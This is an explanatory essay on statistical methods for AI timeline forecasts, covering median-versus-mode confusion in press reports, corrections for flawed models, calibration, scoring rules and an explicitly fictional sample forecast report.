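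The correction was a response to news stories about the group's new model. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". According to TechCentral.ie, he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously "in the early 2030s, rather than in 2027". But 2027 was a mode, and the early 2030s matched Lifland's median for that milestone, while Kokotajlo's was late 2029. The AI Futures Project found similar comparisons in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. Comparing medians for the same milestone gives smaller changes:

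| Median for AGI | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |

The newspapers were therefore right that the forecasts had moved later. The forecasters also accepted some of the blame, because they hadn't prominently displayed their old medians or their new mode. They contacted each publication, but AI Futures Project reports that only one replied, and it denied any error. In August 2026, Lifland still said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that "we could debate" whether the most likely timeline meant the median or the mode.

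This mistake can make a forecast that moved earlier look as if it moved later. The forecaster in the first section had a median of 2036, but the most likely single years were 2031 and 2032. If new evidence moves the whole curve one year earlier, the median becomes 2035. A reporter who compares the old mode of 2031 with the new median would announce a four-year delay.

The group's website added a third statistic, the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. This date can differ a lot from the median date. Suppose a milestone requires two consecutive steps, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years. The median for each step is 2 years, so median inputs give a total of 4 years. But five of the nine possible combinations take 10 years or more, and the median total is 10 years.

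Even a correctly labelled median leaves out the tails. In December 2025 AI Futures Project published Lifland's percentiles for the automated coder, which can be compared with those from August 2026:

| Lifland's forecast | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2032 | 2085 |
| August 2026 | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The median moved two and a half years earlier, but the 10th percentile hardly changed. Someone preparing for the earliest plausible date had no reason to change their plans, apart from any effect of the August forecast's assumption of no slowdown. A shift to later dates can also make a forecast less certain. AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that longer timelines spread the uncertainty over more years in the late tail, where computing and staff grow more slowly.

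### Allowing for a flawed argument

The curve could also be wrong because the reasoning behind it is wrong. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

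Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

For a timeline, suppose a model gives a 90% chance of a milestone by 2035. The forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is seriously flawed, and would give the milestone a 40% chance if it were. Then

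0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 72% + 8% = 80%

With the same allowance for error, other model outputs change like this:

| Model's answer | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 99% | 87% |

Extreme answers move most. Whatever the model's answer, the corrected forecast stays between 8% and 88%.

The 40% should come from evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as a base rate. To estimate the 20%, Ord and colleagues suggest considering the theory, the model and the calculations separately. In a timeline forecast, the theory might be that AI capability depends on effective compute, and the model might be a particular curve for time horizons. A theory or model is adequate if it is accurate enough for the purpose, so a model could be adequate for choosing between decades but not between years. If the theory has a 95% chance of being adequate, the model a 90%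 chance given that theory, and the calculations a 95% chance of being correct, the argument has a 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 81% chance of being sound.

Allowing 5% for calculation errors is probably not excessive. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Audits of working spreadsheets found errors in around 88% of them. Many such errors are harmless, but timeline models can contain serious ones, like the bug in the model behind *AI 2027*.

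A second model helps if it could be sound when the first is flawed. Suppose the second also gives 90%, has the same 20% chance of being flawed, and one sound model is enough to justify the 90%. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is only 4%, and the corrected forecast rises from 80% to 88%. If they share the same flaw, it stays at 80%. Someone's all-things-considered forecast already allows for flawed models, so applying the correction to it would count the same doubt twice.

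### Whether to widen the range

People tend to allow too little for their own mistakes. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, review how often the truth falls outside the ranges that people give:

| Range | Should fall outside | Fell outside |
|---|---|---|
| 50% ranges from experts and the public | 50% | 55–75% |
| 98% ranges from experts and the public | 2% | 20–45% |
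| 98% ranges implied by old measurements of physical constants | 2% | 10–40% |

They also examine 382 forecasts of American energy use in 1990, which the US Department of Energy made between 1983 and 1987. Each forecast had a low, a central and a high figure, with no probabilities attached. In 67 cases, the true figure was more than ten times as far from the central figure as the low or high figure on that side. Later forecasts were generally more accurate, but their ranges were also narrower, so the errors were just as large relative to the ranges. The same could easily happen with AI forecasts as a milestone approaches.

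Weather forecasters are well calibrated because they make many similar forecasts and soon learn the results, which nobody can do for transformative AI.

Hammitt and Shlyakhter's remedy is to assume that the true spread is larger than the stated one by an unknown factor, which gives the curve longer tails. The chance that the true value lies more than two stated standard deviations from the centre then rises from 5% to about 25% with the setting that suits physical measurements, and to almost 50% with the setting that suits energy and population forecasts.

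Widening the range of a timeline forecast also raises the probability it gives to early arrival. Suppose a forecaster uses a log-normal distribution with a median wait of 6 years and a 90% range of 3 to 12 years. Doubling the width on the logarithmic scale makes the range 1.5 to 24 years. The probability of arrival within three years then rises from 5% to 21%, without any new evidence that AI will come early.

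One test is to score each curve by the logarithm of the probability density it gives to the true date. These are the average losses compared with a curve of the right width:

| | Keep the stated width | Double it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated width was right | 0 | 0.32 |
| Should have been twice as wide | 0.81 | 0 |

If those are the only two possibilities, doubling the width is better whenever the chance of overconfidence is above 28%. Still, the 0.32 is a real loss of information. Hammitt and Shlyakhter's method assumes that no forecaster is *under*confident, though they suggest later versions could allow for it. The linear pool of several calibrated forecasts is already too wide, so widening it further would make it worse.

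One test of longer tails used 16 climate scientists' estimates of climate sensitivity. One scientist was certain that the sensitivity was no higher than 1°C. Multiplying the experts' densities therefore left only values between 0.7 and 1.0°C, the only ones nobody had ruled out. Lengthening every tail before multiplying gave nearly the same result as leaving that scientist out. Longer tails made almost no difference to a linear pool.

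A timeline forecaster should lengthen the tails of distributions before multiplying them, but should widen a linear pool (a weighted average of distributions) only if the distributions in it are probably overconfident. When past errors were mostly in one direction, as they were for AI benchmarks, shifting the centre of the forecast will often help more than widening its range.

### One probability, a range, or two scales

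Suppose one group gives a milestone a 20% chance of happening by 2030 and another gives it 40%. A linear pool with equal weights gives 30%. A decision-maker can use that number directly, and anyone can score it later. But the number alone doesn't show whether the groups disagreed or both settled on 30% after years of careful measurement.

Another approach, *imprecise probabilities*, represents uncertainty by a set of probabilities instead of one. Under one version that Elkin and Pettigrew describe, the groups' collective opinion is the whole range from 20% to 40%. This keeps the disagreement visible and requires no weights. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance is above 15%, it is worth taking anywhere in the range, and the groups needn't settle their dispute. If the threshold is 25%, the precaution is worth taking at 40% but not at 20%, so the range alone doesn't determine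 what to do.

Adding sources can also widen a range of this kind but never narrow it. A third group that gives 1% would stretch the range to 1–40%, however poor its reasons. New evidence can widen it too, as when a likelihood ratio of 2 turns 20–40% into 33–57%. Readers may also misunderstand what a range covers. Lifland and colleagues published a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, which apparently spans several authors' separate answers but could easily be read as one person's uncertainty.

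The IPCC states likelihood and confidence separately. Hammitt and Shlyakhter note that in its early reports it didn't specify how probable its range for climate sensitivity was. Now "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. *Confidence* is a judgment based on how good the evidence is and how well the sources agree. In 2021 the IPCC called a sensitivity of 2 to 5°C very likely, with high confidence in the lower limit and medium confidence in the upper one.

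Giving a confidence level with each probability tells readers which end of a forecast's range is less secure, which the probabilities alone don't show. But it doesn't tell them how to act on a 90% probability held with medium confidence. Some readers will discount the 90%, even though the experts who chose it may already have allowed for the weak evidence. Basing confidence on agreement between sources is also risky for AI timelines, because the sources overlap so much. An AI forecaster who uses a confidence scale should base it on the effective number of sources instead.

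A forecaster can express how firm a probability is more precisely by saying how much a particular observation would change it. Under the rule Hammitt and Shlyakhter give for such statements, the possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, must average to the present one. If a test result will move a 30% forecast to either 50% or 20%, the chance of moving to 50% has to be one third. A forecaster who expects the probability to be higher on average after the test should raise it now.

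Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing such observations in advance as triggers for reassessing plans. Their examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research.

A timeline forecast is probably most useful as a single curve, presented with the curves that other weights would produce and a few statements of this kind. Readers can use and score the single curve, and the rest shows them how much it depends on disputed choices.

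### Scoring a forecast before the event

A *proper* scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The Brier score, which squares each error, is proper, and lower scores are better. Suppose someone believes an event has a 30% chance. Reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 0%. Without the squaring, reporting 30% would give 0.42 and reporting 0% would give 0.30, so the rule would reward people for claiming a certainty they don't have.

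Nobody can score a forecast for 2035 in 2026, but most timeline methods also imply something about the next year or two. A forecaster can give probabilities for next year's time horizons, revenue, benchmark results and uplift reported in surveys, then score them once the results are in.

When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, they calculated a pace of progress rather than a proper score. The scenario gave single figures, without ranges. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, which an 80% range of $15–25 billion would have contained and one of $17.5–18.5 billion would have missed. Their comparison can't distinguish between two such forecasts. They also cite a separate survey whose respondents expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%. But the respondents also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half, so a single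 indicator could have made them look either too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Scores from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* describes how to split an average Brier score into calibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. Uncertainty is the score from giving every question the overall base rate. It is 0.25 for a set in which half the events happen and 0.09 for one in which a tenth do, so a score of 0.10 is excellent on the first set and slightly worse than the base rate on the second. Bo, Budescu and colleagues go further in *An IRT forecasting model*, adjusting estimates of forecasters' skill for the difficulty of each question.

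The main obstacle is the number of questions needed. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* simulates a perfect forecaster and a noisy one answering unrelated questions. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, the difference between them is statistically significant less than half the time. To find the best forecasters, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend starting with thousands of people and at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, then picking the top 2%. They acknowledge that this is impractical when questions take many years to resolve.

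AI questions are also correlated, because one unexpectedly good model can settle many of them. If the scores on 100 questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, they provide only about as much evidence as nine independent questions. Some disagreements also don't affect near-term questions. Two people could give identical forecasts of time horizons through 2027, while one thinks an automated coder needs a time horizon of a month and the other thinks it needs a century. They would get the same scores even if they expected the automated coder years apart.

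### A model report

This forecast is fictional and dated December 2026.

The milestone is an AI system that can do every job people do entirely at a computer, at least as well as an experienced professional and at no greater cost. It counts as soon as the system exists, even if the developer hasn't released it. The overall chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is 40%. This assumes a 20% chance of a substantial deliberate slowdown before 2030, with a 45% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 if there is no slowdown and a 20% chance if there is one.

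| Component | Weight | By 2028 | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolations | 50% | 30% | 60% | 85% | 92% | 96% |
| Forecasters' judgments | 30% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Fallback, if neither is sound | 20% | 2% | 5% | 15% | 35% | 60% |
| Linear pool | 100% | 18% | 40% | 64% | 77% | 87% |

The median is early 2033, although 2029 and 2030 are the most likely single years. There is a 13% chance that the milestone comes after 2070 or never. The first row merges two extrapolations that use the same benchmark results. The second row pools three groups of forecasters, starting from a 10% chance by 2030 and assuming that their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The fallback is based on how long earlier technologies took and corrects for flawed arguments.

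| Change | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Equal weights for the three rows | 32% |
| Weights of 70%, 15% and 15% | 47% |
| Fallback's weight doubled to 40% | 31% |
| Geometric mean of odds instead of a linear pool | 35% |
| Forecasters' error correlation of 0.4 | 44% |
| Forecasters' error correlation of 1 | 39% |

At the end of 2027, the forecaster will check whether an AI has completed at least half of a set of month-long software projects unaided in an independent test. The three rows put the chance of this at 80%, 50% and 20%, which pool to 59%. The forecaster will then reweight the rows by how well they predicted the result. This will raise the chance of the milestone by 2030 to 49% if an AI has succeeded, or lower it to 28% if none has.
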